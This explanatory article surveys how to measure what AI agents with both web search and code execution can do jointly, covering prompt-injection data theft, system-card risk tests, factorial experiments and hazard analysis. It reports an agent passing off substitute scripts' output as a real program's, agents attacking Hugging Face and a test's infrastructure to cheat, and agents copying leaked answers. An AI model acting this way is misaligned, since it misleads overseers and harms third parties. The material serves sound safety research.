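Willison advises people who combine tools themselves to never give an agent all three parts of the trifecta. Removing any one part prevents the theft but also takes away something useful.

Without private data, the agent can't work on the user's own files or accounts. Without untrusted content, it has to stay on a list of approved sites, which defeats much of the purpose of web search. Blocking the agent from sending data out is often the least limiting choice, and software companies have usually fixed reported cases this way. However, cutting off the sandbox's network access also keeps the agent from getting many useful libraries and datasets.

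OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes how the company limited its agent's features to make it more secure. The agent combined a browser, a terminal for running code and connections to users' accounts. At launch, OpenAI allowed programs in the terminal to download only images and certain datasets, such as official statistics. To stop attackers from extracting details from earlier conversations, it also switched off ChatGPT's memory, which made the agent less personal.

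The browser could still send data, so OpenAI trained the agent to ask the user before actions such as buying something or sending an email. In a test, it asked in 91% of the cases where it should have, which OpenAI considers an underestimate. On sensitive sites such as a bank's, the agent also paused if the user stopped watching. These safeguards make theft harder, but the user can no longer leave the agent to work alone.

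Companies also sell filters that try to detect injected instructions, often with the claim that they stop 95% of attacks. Willison considers 95% a failing grade in web security. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who makes 15 attempts succeeds with probability

1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 54%.

### How often injected instructions succeed

In 2025 tests, ChatGPT agent's resistance to malicious instructions varied with the type of attack. On artificial web pages, the model ignored 99.5% of irrelevant or malicious instructions. It resisted 78% of visual browser attacks aimed at data already in the conversation, but only 67% of attacks that required it to fetch the data first. OpenAI's earlier browsing agent, Operator, resisted 75% of that last type with the o3 model. These figures exclude the effect of the product's filters and confirmations.

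Newer models resist injection attacks much better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the share of automated injection attacks the model withstood rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures fell from about 1 in 27 to 1 in 480. In tests by the security company Gray Swan, using 1,810 selected attacks, the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeded was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

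According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had no failures in 129 browser scenarios. Even if every scenario were equally difficult, that result would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%. In a broader Gray Swan test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts. A fixed set of attacks can't include those that people invent later. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

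An attacker can publish many pages, so the success rate of prompt injection over repeated attempts measures the danger better than the rate for a single attempt. Developers haven't always reported this figure. VentureBeat noted that the system card for GPT-5.2 had injection scores but no breakdown by type of agent or number of attempts, and that Google's card for Gemini 3 described improvements without giving absolute success rates.

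### Assessing the whole product

A developer testing whether a product is dangerous has to decide which tools to enable. OpenAI, for example, enabled different tools for different risks when it tested ChatGPT agent.

OpenAI's High level in biology means that a system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but treated it as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution. Earlier models were already close to the threshold, and OpenAI reasoned that a series of small improvements could take a model past it. *Risky Business*, by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, presents this caution as an example for other developers.

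These are some of the tests behind the decision, along with the cybersecurity challenges:

| Test | Web browsing | Code execution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 350 questions | On | Not specified | No better than earlier models |
| Faulty laboratory protocols, 108 questions | On | Not specified | Best of the models, below the median expert |
| Expert biology that needs a literature search, 10 questions | On | Available | 4 correct, against an average of 1.5 for o3 |
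| Cybersecurity challenges, over 100 | Off | On | About the same as o3 |

With browsing on, an agent may find a test question's answer online and get a high score without solving the problem. Leaked answers had already affected the protocol questions, where o3's score fell below its published 43% after OpenAI did more to remove leaked material. Turning browsing off prevents this, but then the test covers only code execution, so the cybersecurity results can't show whether the agent would do better if it could look up a method before running code. No test compared search alone, code alone and both together, so it's impossible to calculate how much combining them adds.

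Testers from SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, came closest to assessing the combination, because they used the product through ChatGPT. The product performed about as well as o3 on tasks where retrieving and analysing several sources helped little, and better where it helped a lot. But the ten biology questions are weak evidence for this, because an agent with a 15% chance of answering each one correctly would get at least four right about 5% of the time by luck.

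Software faults made the results harder to interpret. During two sets of SecureBio's tests, the product apparently changed and began answering after one short step of reasoning, and it scored below o3. In another test, the agent couldn't install a biological design program, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the real program's. OpenAI treats its test scores as lower bounds, since better software around the model might raise them. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, an outside review, says the product performs similarly to models such as o3.

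Seven other experts each spent three to five hours with a version trained not to refuse requests. They expected it to be most helpful to graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. They thought novices would still lack practical skills and judgement, and that some of the model's errors could set even semi-experienced people back by months. No novices took part, so the claims about them are the experts' predictions.

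Newer system cards also report how agents behave in realistic working environments. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Opus 5 covers malicious use of agents that write code or operate a computer, as well as influence operations that an agent runs by itself. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in workplace software for email, browsing and sales, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, and counted the harmful outcomes. Written rules on when to ask the user barely changed how often Astra disclosed data improperly, which was 4.3% of cases without the rules and 4.5% with them. The same rules helped GPT-5.6 Sol more, cutting its rate from 14.1% to 8.8%.

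OpenAI's highest risk level, Critical, also depends on what a model can do with tools. OpenAI rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack from only a general goal. Astra was the first model to receive this rating, and OpenAI says it has these abilities "with the right tools and access". The company monitors all of the released model's tool use for misaligned behaviour, which may catch tool combinations that no test included.

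Testing such a system can itself cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then tightened the controls on its training and tests. It also built a test that gives the agent an extremely difficult security problem and a chance to cheat by attacking the test's infrastructure. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that infrastructure in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra did so in none. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also refers to "increased uncertainty" after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

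### A trial with novices

A model that scores well on biology questions may not help a beginner in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without guidance on five tasks that represent steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus that doesn't cause disease. In one group, 76 people used the internet without language models, while the other 77 used the internet and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with safety filters off.

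The main outcome, which the researchers had chosen in advance, was completing the three core tasks. Four people with models (5.2%) and five with the internet alone (6.6%) completed them, a difference that isn't statistically significant (P = 0.759). Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a large drop in the success rate to more than a doubling. The researchers estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

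Other results suggest that the models helped a little. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others (P = 0.059). The group with models also did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In an analysis of all five tasks added after the trial, the researchers estimated that people with models were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

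The trial doesn't isolate the effect of combining search with code. Both groups could search the web, but only one had access to language models, and the researchers didn't vary those models' tools. Isolating the effect would require four groups, whose models had no tools, search only, code only, or both. Participants also had to do the physical work, for which both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. Code might matter more for the computational work, since the models often made mistakes when participants asked them to analyse genetic sequences.

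The age of the models is another limit. Participants started with models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before the study ended. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a good estimate of worst-case risk, or of the models' effect when developers add more tools and software around them.

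## Finding joint capabilities and measuring them

The four-way comparison that the novice trial lacked also works for agents, and it costs far less because nobody has to spend eight weeks in a laboratory. But it can only measure performance on tasks that someone has already chosen, so researchers first have to find tasks where the two tools might achieve more together than separately.

### Transcripts, written tasks and tasks that a model proposes

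Transcripts record sequences of tool calls that nobody planned. A researcher can use a script to flag every run in which one tool's output appears in a request to the other, for example when a figure from a web page reappears in the agent's code or an error message reappears in a search query. The researcher can then rerun the flagged tasks with one tool switched off to see whether the agent needed both.

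This method shows only what the agent did with the tasks and settings it was given. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked an agent built on the small model Qwen3-8B what a character says in an online video. The agent requested a nonexistent video-analysis tool 15 times and ran out of turns. When the researchers let it reason in writing before acting, it made one web search and found the line. Anyone who had read only the first transcript would have concluded that the agent couldn't do the task.

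A researcher who suspects a joint capability can write tasks to test for it. Each task needs a fact that isn't in the model's training data, so that the agent has to search, and a calculation too long to write out, so that it has to run code. The electricity tariff task and the inflation question in *OfficeQA Pro* both meet these requirements.

Hand-written tasks can confirm a joint capability that someone already had in mind, but they don't reveal the ones nobody thought of. They also can't show how common joint capabilities are. If the researcher discards every task that the agent solves with one tool, the remaining tasks will show a large interaction because of that selection. Some tasks will remain only because the agent happened to fail them when it had one tool, so the final measurement needs new runs.

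A model can propose many more tasks. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025), one model acts as a scientist and invents open-ended tasks for a "subject" model, which may be a copy of itself. A model also scores the answers. The method found thousands of capabilities and some surprising failures in models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families, and the automated scores agreed closely with scores people gave in surveys.

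To find joint capabilities this way, a researcher would use an agent as the subject and run each proposed task with neither tool, with each tool alone and with both. With many tasks, some would look like joint capabilities by luck. If an agent has a 50% chance of solving a task whatever tools it has, it will succeed with both tools and fail in the other three conditions 6.25% of the time (0.5⁴), or on about 62 of 1,000 such tasks. A second set of runs would reduce that to about four. Repetition would still miss any joint capability for which the scientist model proposed no task.

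### Hazard analysis with STPA

The methods above start from tasks. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers use on aircraft and self-driving cars, starts from the harm to avoid. It looks for accidents that come from the way parts of a system control one another, even when no part breaks. Following the description in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), an analyst would:

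1. List the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows what gives commands to what and what feedback comes back.
3. Check each command for ways in which it could be unsafe.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe command.
5. Write a safety requirement for each risk.

In an agent, the model's tool requests are the commands and the tool results are the feedback. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) uses a checklist of six ways in which a command can go wrong. Applied to search and code, it might produce these entries:

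| Problem with the command | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Absent | The agent calculates with remembered prices and never searches for current ones. |
| Incorrect | The program contains last year's figure. |
| Mistimed | The agent looks up a command only after running it on the user's only copy of a file. |
| Wrong order | The agent opens private files and then reads a stranger's web page. |
| Prolonged | The agent repeats a faulty calculation until a weak check happens to pass it. |
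| Stopped early | The harness ends the search before the agent finds a revised figure. |

The analyst then writes each unsafe command in a fixed form that gives its source, type, action, context and hazard. For the folder of bank statements, an entry could be "The model (source) makes (type) a page fetch (action) while its context window holds account numbers and a stranger's instructions (context), so private data may reach an attacker (hazard)."

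This entry exists only because both tools feed the same context. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes combining STPA with information flow control, in which software enforces rules on where data may go. For the bank statements, such a rule could block every fetch once the agent has opened a private file, regardless of the model's output.

STPA can therefore find a dangerous combination before anyone has seen it happen. It doesn't give a success rate, so it doesn't show whether a theft is likely or something the model would almost never manage, and it isn't designed to find useful capabilities. It is also hard to carry out. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* reports that language models helped by working through the checklist systematically, but using them makes the analysis depend on software that may have its own faults.

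*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to that software. It identifies hazards such as a model call that the software never logs and two results that come from different model versions without anyone noticing. Either fault would also spoil an experiment on an agent's tools.

### The four-condition experiment

To measure a joint capability, a researcher runs the same model on the same tasks, with the same budget, in four conditions: neither tool, search only, code only and both. Statisticians call this a 2 × 2 factorial design. If p is the success rate in each condition, the interaction is

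I = p(both) − p(search) − p(code) + p(neither).

Suppose these are the results:

| | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Without search | 10% | 15% |
| With search | 20% | 60% |

Then I = 60 − 20 − 15 + 10 = 35 percentage points. Code adds 5 points when the agent can't search and 40 points when it can, and the interaction is the difference between these two gains. The gains from search, 10 points without code and 45 with it, also differ by 35 points.

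Keeping the conditions separate takes some care. The sandbox must be offline, and the search tool can't use dynamic filtering, because then the "search only" agent would already be running code. The prompt shouldn't tell an agent to use a tool it doesn't have, and all runs should use the same model version.

Budgets are harder to equalise. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), tool descriptions take up tokens before the agent starts work, so with a fixed budget, an agent with two tools has slightly less left for the task. It may also need more rounds, because it has to search and then compute. A tight budget could therefore hide a joint capability, so it's worth repeating the experiment with a larger one.

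*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also warns that an ablation's result depends on the configuration from which the component was removed. It recommends factorial experiments for estimating interactions when the budget allows. Otherwise, it suggests changing one component at a time, which is usually enough to expose the first unsupported claim about what caused a gain. Such changes can show that search contributed nothing, but they don't measure the interaction between search and code execution unless they happen to cover all four conditions.

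### How precise the estimate is

With 200 independent tasks in each condition, the standard error of I in the example is

√[(0.60 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.90) / 200] ≈ 0.056.

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 11 points, either way. It runs from 24 to 46 points, so this interaction is clearly above zero. An interaction of 5 points would not be clearly above zero with an interval this wide. Narrowing the interval to ±5 points would take about 950 tasks per condition.

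Measuring an interaction takes many runs because the errors in four success rates add up. If the rates are all fairly similar, it takes about twice as many tasks per condition as comparing two conditions at the same precision. There are also twice as many conditions, so the total number of runs is about four times as large.

Using the same tasks in every condition usually helps when comparing conditions, because an easy task tends to be easy in all of them. For example, *AutoformBench* (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 on the same 341 tasks in Anthropic's Claude Code harness and in the benchmark's own agent loop. The tasks test whether agents can express advanced mathematics in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Claude Opus 5 solved 218 tasks in Claude Code and 211 in the other loop. The results differed on only 33 tasks, with 20 solved only in Claude Code and 13 only in the other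 loop.

The two harnesses differ by about 2 points. Because both were run on the same tasks, the 95% interval for the difference is about ±3 points, instead of the roughly ±7 it would have been with separate sets of tasks. The interval still includes zero, so the result doesn't establish which harness is better.

For the four-condition experiment, the researcher can calculate

d = y(both) − y(search) − y(code) + y(neither)

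for each task, where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The average of d is I, and the spread of d gives the interval. A task that the agent solves only with both tools has d = 1. One that it solves with either tool or both, but not without tools, has d = −1.

### Why the scale matters

An interaction can change its size, and even its sign, with the scale. Suppose an agent succeeds 50% of the time with neither tool, 70% with either one and 85% with both. In probability,

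I = 85 − 70 − 70 + 50 = −5 points,

as though the tools got slightly in each other's way.

The odds of success, which are the success rate divided by the failure rate, give a different result. Each tool alone raises the odds from 1 to 2.33. If the second tool multiplied them by 2.33 again, they would reach 5.44, which corresponds to a success rate of 84.5%. That is almost exactly what happened. On the scale of log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, the interaction is

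ln(0.85/0.15) − 2 ln(0.70/0.30) + ln(0.50/0.50) ≈ 0.04.

A third approach is to count failures. Each tool alone removes 40% of them, cutting the failure rate from 50% to 30%. If adding the second tool removed 40% of the remaining failures, 18% of runs would fail. With both tools, only 15% fail, so by this measure each tool is slightly more effective when the other is available.

Percentage points make sense if the question is how many more tasks the agent will complete. But an agent that already succeeds 90% of the time can't gain 20 points, so points tend to produce negative interactions near the top of the scale. Log-odds are often fairer there. A researcher should choose the scale before seeing the results and publish all four rates so that readers can recalculate the interaction.

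If search alone doesn't change the success rate, but adding search to code raises it, the interaction is positive on any sensible scale. A joint capability in the strict sense always meets this condition, because neither tool alone achieves anything. The earlier example with a 35-point interaction doesn't quite meet it, but its interaction is also clearly positive in log-odds, at about 1.3.

### What two or three conditions can show

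Most published tests compare an agent that has no tools with one that has all of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 does this on Humanity's Last Exam. One configuration could only reason. The other also had web search, page fetches, code execution, programs that could call tools, and automatic summaries that let it use up to 3 million tokens. The configuration with tools scored 53.0%, but the comparison doesn't show how much each feature contributed to its lead.

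An agent's scores with neither tool and with both are not enough to determine the interaction, I, even approximately, even if nothing else differs between the two tests. Suppose an agent scores 10% with neither tool and 60% with both. If each tool alone leaves the score at 10%, I is +50 points. If search alone raises it to 60% and code alone leaves it at 10%, I is zero. If each tool alone raises it to 60%, I is −50 points.

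Some pairs of scores differ in the model as well as the tools. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) lists the best scores on the exam as of August 2025: 25.4% for Grok 4 without tools and 50.7% for Grok 4 Heavy with web search.

When an agent has both tools, the loss from removing search is p(both) − p(code), and the loss from removing code is p(both) − p(search). The total gain from having both tools is p(both) − p(neither). The interaction equals the sum of the two losses minus the total gain. In the 35-point example, the agent loses 45 points without search and 40 without code, which sum to 85, but the total gain is only 50. The extra 35 points are the joint gain, which is counted in both losses because the agent loses it when either tool is removed.

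Without the "neither" rate, a researcher can still set limits on I. If adding a tool never lowers the rate, p(neither) must lie between zero and the lower of the two one-tool rates. If the rates are 60% with both tools, 20% with search alone and 15% with code alone, I must be between 25 and 40 percentage points.

Anthropic's card does contain complete sets of four results for another pair of factors, the model version and an image-cropping tool. On FigQA, a test of reading scientific figures, the tool raised Opus 4.5's score from 56.6% to 69.4% and Opus 4.6's from 58.0% to 78.3%. The interaction was 7.5 points, meaning the tool raised the newer model's score by that much more. On MMMU-Pro, a test with images from many college subjects, the interaction was only 0.1 points, so the tool's extra value to the newer model depended on the task.

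### Agentic Reasoning and its lead over Search-o1

Wu, Zhu and Liu (2025), in *Agentic Reasoning*, make a strong claim for pairing search with code. They say the two tools are enough for most tasks, including expert ones, and that more tools can lower performance because the model may choose the wrong one. Their main evidence comes from GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Search-o1 is an earlier system that searches while it reasons. These are the percentages correct on the 198 hardest questions:

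| System | Physics | Chemistry | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-o1 | 77.9 | 47.3 | 78.9 |
| Agentic Reasoning | 88.1 | 58.3 | 79.6 |

These gains don't isolate what code adds to search, because Agentic Reasoning also has a memory called Mind Map, which turns the model's reasoning into a graph of facts and relationships that it can query later. It also delegates work to other models, with one writing the code and another summarising web pages in light of the current reasoning. Any of these could account for the lead of 10 or 11 points in physics and chemistry. The biology lead is negligible. Most of the paper's biology scores are multiples of 1/19, so that group probably had only 19 questions.

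Wu and colleagues' other analyses don't separate the effects of search and code. Their evidence for the memory is a riddle it helped the model solve and a 72% win rate against experienced players at Werewolf, a game of hidden roles. They found that for a given research question, runs with more tool calls tended to produce better reports, but this correlation doesn't show which calls helped. Across different questions the relationship reversed, because harder questions led to more calls and lower pass rates.

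In one published medical example, an agent used code to calculate a suitable oxygen level for a patient from a standard equation, and searched the web for a suitable air pressure. Both results went into one treatment plan, but neither step depended on the other. The equation is also short enough to work out in text, without running code.

### The closest results to a full experiment

Complete four-condition results for web search and code are hard to find. Żywot and colleagues come close. Their agent has one model that plans and passes jobs to a web searcher, a coder and a file reader, while a structured memory keeps the intermediate results. They removed each part in turn and, separately, tested the planning model without tools. The last column treats these scores as the four conditions:

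| Benchmark | Both | Search, no code | Code, no search | No tools | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 23.0 | 21.2 | 13.3 | 8.5 | −3.0 |
| MuSiQue (linked facts) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 4.0 | 6.0 | +0.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| GPQA (science) | 58.6 | 59.6 | 57.1 | 50.0 | −8.1 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 55.0 | 60.0 | 58.3 | 36.7 | −26.6 |

The large negative figure for AIME comes from a mismatched baseline. The agent without tools also had no structured memory and no file reader. The full agent made no tool calls on AIME, so its tools can't explain its lead over the agent without them. Removing only the memory lowered the score to 36.7%, the same as the score without tools. The same flaw affects GPQA, where removing the memory lowered the score to 50.5%.

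GAIA is the fairest test of the five because the agent used its tools heavily there. Removing search lowered the score by 9.7 points, while removing the coder lowered it by 1.8 points, or three questions out of 165. A proper baseline, with the memory and file reader in place, would probably score above 8.5%, which would move the interaction towards zero or above it. The interaction is also uncertain by roughly ±11 points, assuming the conditions are independent. There is therefore no evidence of a joint capability here, but a modest one remains possible. Qwen3-8B is also a small model, and a stronger one might combine the tools better.

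Two studies of trained agents lack some of the conditions needed to calculate the interaction between search and code. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to teach a 3B model to reason with both tools. Removing search lowered the agent's score on factual questions by 32.5 points but raised its mathematics score slightly, from 60.5% to 62.7%. Removing code lowered the mathematics score by 17.7 points and the factual score by less than one point. Search therefore helped mostly with factual questions, and code mostly with mathematics. On a set of more complex tasks, the agent scored 36.0% with search alone and 13.8% with code alone, but the interaction can't be calculated because there is no score with neither tool.

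*MARS* (2025) describes an agent with Python, Google Search and Google Scholar that scored highest on Humanity's Last Exam (7.38%) when it had all three. *MARS* concludes that tools are "not simply additive" from the fact that removing one sometimes improved the score in a subject. That evidence doesn't quite support the conclusion, because tools are non-additive only if the effect of one depends on whether the agent has another. A tool that always lowers the agent's chemistry score by two points, whatever other tools it has, is harmful but still additive.

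*Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) has the most complete design. It tests all eight combinations of three tools: a specialised translation model, feedback from running Lean, and search for unknown definitions. This allows two estimates of the interaction between search and running code, one with the translation model and one without it. For the condition with no tools, the researchers used a single attempt outside the agent loop, arguing that a loop without tools amounts to ordinary text generation. But a model in a loop could still reread and revise its answer, so some of the gain they credit to a tool may come from the loop.

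*AutoformBench* reports related results on 72 problems. With all the tools, GPT-5.6 Sol and a Gemini model each solved 36 to 44 problems per run. When they couldn't run Lean, GPT-5.6 Sol solved four and the Gemini model solved one. With only file operations, each solved one. Search therefore added at most three problems when the models couldn't check their code. With other tool sets that let them run Lean, they apparently solved 36 to 45 problems, about as many as with all the tools, which suggests that running Lean helped far more than searching.

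### When another tool adds nothing or does harm

Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, tested models on difficult questions in finance and law. Professionals had written a list of weighted criteria for each question, and a model, o4-mini, graded the answers against them. The researchers ran 300 finance questions and 250 legal ones without tools, with web search, and for three models with both search and a code interpreter. These are the scores out of 100:

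| Field and model | No tools | Search | Search and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.6 | 20.7 | not tested |
| Finance, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.3 | 29.0 | not tested |
| Finance, GPT-5 | 39.4 | 38.2 | 38.1 |
| Finance, o3 | 33.6 | 34.7 | 34.2 |
| Finance, Grok 4 Fast | 31.4 | 33.3 | 32.5 |
| Law, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.7 | 25.5 | not tested |
| Law, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.4 | 28.1 | not tested |
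| Law, GPT-5 | 37.7 | 38.3 | 38.3 |
| Law, o3 | 35.2 | 39.8 | 40.0 |
| Law, Grok 4 Fast | 32.5 | 37.4 | 37.7 |

Search lowered five of the ten scores. Akyürek and colleagues attribute this mainly to models relying too much on outside sources and failing to give a coherent answer. Adding code to search changed scores by less than one point. The researchers write that code helped only Grok in finance, but their table shows that score falling from 33.3 to 32.5.

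The researchers had designed these questions so that a model could answer them by reasoning alone, so tools could add little, as in Baek's operations research runs. They also ran each condition only once. The results are good evidence that a second tool can be useless on such questions, but measuring the interaction between search and code would also require a condition with code alone.

Żywot and colleagues describe how search can make a model's answers worse. When they gave Qwen3-8B direct access to tools without letting it reason first, its GPQA score fell from 44.9% to 39.9%. In one failure, the model could recall the correct value of an identifier, but a search returned a wrong one and the coder used it in a calculation. In other cases, a search returned nothing and the model reported that it had insufficient information, although it could have answered correctly from memory.

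Lou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool Illusion*, tested a different kind of tool on agents that operate websites. These agents normally click and type. The added tools were ready-made functions that each replace a series of clicks, such as one that searches a shop. In one of the three systems people had written the functions, and in the other two a language model had. These are success rates on the WebArena benchmark, in percent, without and then with the tools:

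| System | Who wrote the tools | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid-Agent | People | 36.5 → 49.9 | 19.3 → 38.9 | 10.1 → 22.5 |
| WALT | GPT-5-mini | 52.9 → 50.9 | 46.2 → 46.0 | 24.4 → 28.6 |
| SkillWeaver | GPT-4o | 39.2 → 37.4 | 26.0 → 27.3 | 11.0 → 13.1 |

The human-written tools helped every model, but the model-written tools reliably helped only models clearly weaker than the one that wrote them. GPT-5-mini also benefited from new tools that GPT-5 wrote. Agents never called many of SkillWeaver's tools, and a large tool library can raise costs because the tool descriptions take up tokens.

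This dependence on the model may explain some contradictory findings. One earlier study concluded that weaker models benefit more from tools, and another concluded the opposite, but each tested a narrow selection of models and tools. An interaction between search and code could also vary by model, so a result for one model is weak evidence about another.

Agents with fewer tools can also cost less without performing worse. In an experiment with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, some agents could act only through a single code-execution tool, while others had more tools. Their success rates were statistically indistinguishable, both on artificial computing tasks and on changes to real software. The single-tool agents cost less than the cheapest alternative, or about the same, in three of the four combinations of agent and task type. In the fourth, Claude Code on real software, they cost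 14.4% more, though that difference could be due to chance. None of these agents had web search, so the experiment didn't test combining it with code execution, but it shows that cost is worth measuring as well as success.

### Leaked answers

Han and colleagues measured how often agents with web search find leaked test answers. They checked the sources that three of Perplexity's search agents retrieved for copies of test sets on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. For about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, each agent found a copy that included the answers. The rates were about 1% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and between 1.9% and 4.2% on GPQA. In some transcripts, the agent found that its own answer differed from the dataset's and switched to the dataset's answer.

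Blocking Hugging Face lowered accuracy on the affected questions by about 15%. If that means percentage points, the effect on the whole exam is only about half a point, which can still matter when the leading models have close scores. Leaks also come from other sources. When Han and colleagues limited search to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell but stayed well above the scores without search. Some of that fall may reflect the loss of useful newer pages.

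Leakage affects the interaction less than it affects the apparent value of search. Suppose the agent in the 35-point example finds leaked answers for 3% of the tasks and copies them whenever it can search. Its score rises from 20% to 22.4% with search alone and from 60% to 61.2% with both tools. The measured gain from search alone therefore rises from 10 to 12.4 points, while the interaction drops from 35 to 33.8. This calculation assumes that leaks are equally easy to find with or without code execution. If the agent runs more searches when it has both tools, it may find more leaked answers, which could make the measured interaction too large.

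When Anthropic ran Opus 4.6 on Humanity's Last Exam, it blocked known sources of leaked answers in both the search and fetch tools. Another Claude model then read every transcript and flagged suspicious ones. People checked those, and Anthropic counted the confirmed cases as wrong. Anthropic also slightly lowered its published BrowseComp scores for Opus 4.6 after a better review found more answers that the model had reached in unintended ways.

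In a four-condition experiment, dropping a leaked task from all four conditions is better than marking it wrong. Only agents with search can find leaked answers, so marking the task wrong would lower only their scores, even when they could have solved it honestly. New, unpublished questions avoid most of the problem. They are the only good option for tasks like the tariff comparison, where limiting the search to old pages would remove information the agent needs.

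## Why tests of the parts do not predict the whole

A four-condition experiment takes many runs, and a developer would need a new one for each model, harness and kind of task. Component tests cost less to run, and developers already run them. If an agent's scores with search alone and with code alone were enough to predict its score with both, developers could skip the full experiment. A short proof shows that no general formula can make this prediction, but the proof rules out less than it first appears to.

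### A proof with three capabilities

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) represents a system as a set of capabilities and a set of rules. Under a rule S → T, a system with every capability in S also gains every capability in T. Mathematicians call this structure a directed hypergraph. In an ordinary graph, each arrow runs from one point to another, so it can represent "search gives the agent current prices". An arrow in a hypergraph can start from several points, so it can also represent "current prices and a year of meter readings together give the cheapest tariff".

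To find everything a system can do, start with the set A of capabilities it has and apply the rules until nothing new appears:

C₀ = A

Cᵢ₊₁ = Cᵢ plus the set T of every rule S → T for which all of S is in Cᵢ.

The final set is called the closure of A, written cl(A). The calculation always ends, because every round except the last adds at least one capability and the system has a finite number of them.

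Spera's example has three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, and a single rule, {u₁, u₂} → {f}. The closures are

cl({u₁}) = {u₁}

cl({u₂}) = {u₂}

cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}.

Suppose that f is forbidden, and that a system is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. A system with only u₁ or only u₂ is safe, but a system with both is unsafe. In the bank statement example, u₁ could be a search tool that reads strangers' pages and can send requests out, u₂ could be code with access to the statements, and f could be the leak. The proof doesn't depend on whether f is harmful, so it also covers useful results.

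The failure can occur only if some rule has at least two preconditions. If every rule has just one, then cl(A ∪ B) = cl(A) ∪ cl(B), and combining two safe systems always gives a safe one.

A system with the same three capabilities but no rules would give the same results as Spera's in tests of u₁ alone and u₂ alone, but it would never reach f. No formula based only on the component results can distinguish the two systems, as with the two imagined agents that had equal one-tool scores. Testing every pair wouldn't always be enough either, because a rule can have three preconditions, as Willison's lethal trifecta does, and any two are safe without the third.

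### What the proof assumes

Spera describes the counterexample as intentionally minimal and acknowledges that the observation is old. Logicians knew it from systems of "if p and q, then r" rules, and security researchers have studied for decades how a user can combine harmless permissions into a forbidden one. Spera says that applying it to AI agents is new, as are the checking methods built on it. A provisional patent covers those methods, and Spera works for a company, Minerva CQ, so Spera has a commercial interest in the conclusion that component checks are not enough.

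That interest hardly matters for the three-capability proof, which anyone can verify by hand. The rest of the paper needs more caution, because the same example contradicts its theorem of diminishing returns, under which a new capability never adds more to a large system than to a small one. In the example, u₂ adds only itself to an empty system but adds both itself and f to a system that already has u₁.

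A second theorem concerns minimal unsafe sets, which are unsafe but become safe if they lose any one member. The definition gives a fast way to check whether a given set is one of these, which is to calculate the closure of the whole set and then the closure with each member left out in turn. For the trifecta, that takes four quick calculations. This contradicts Spera's statement that the check is coNP-complete, which would mean that a fast method is unlikely to exist. Listing all the minimal unsafe sets of a large system can still take very long, because there may be exponentially many.

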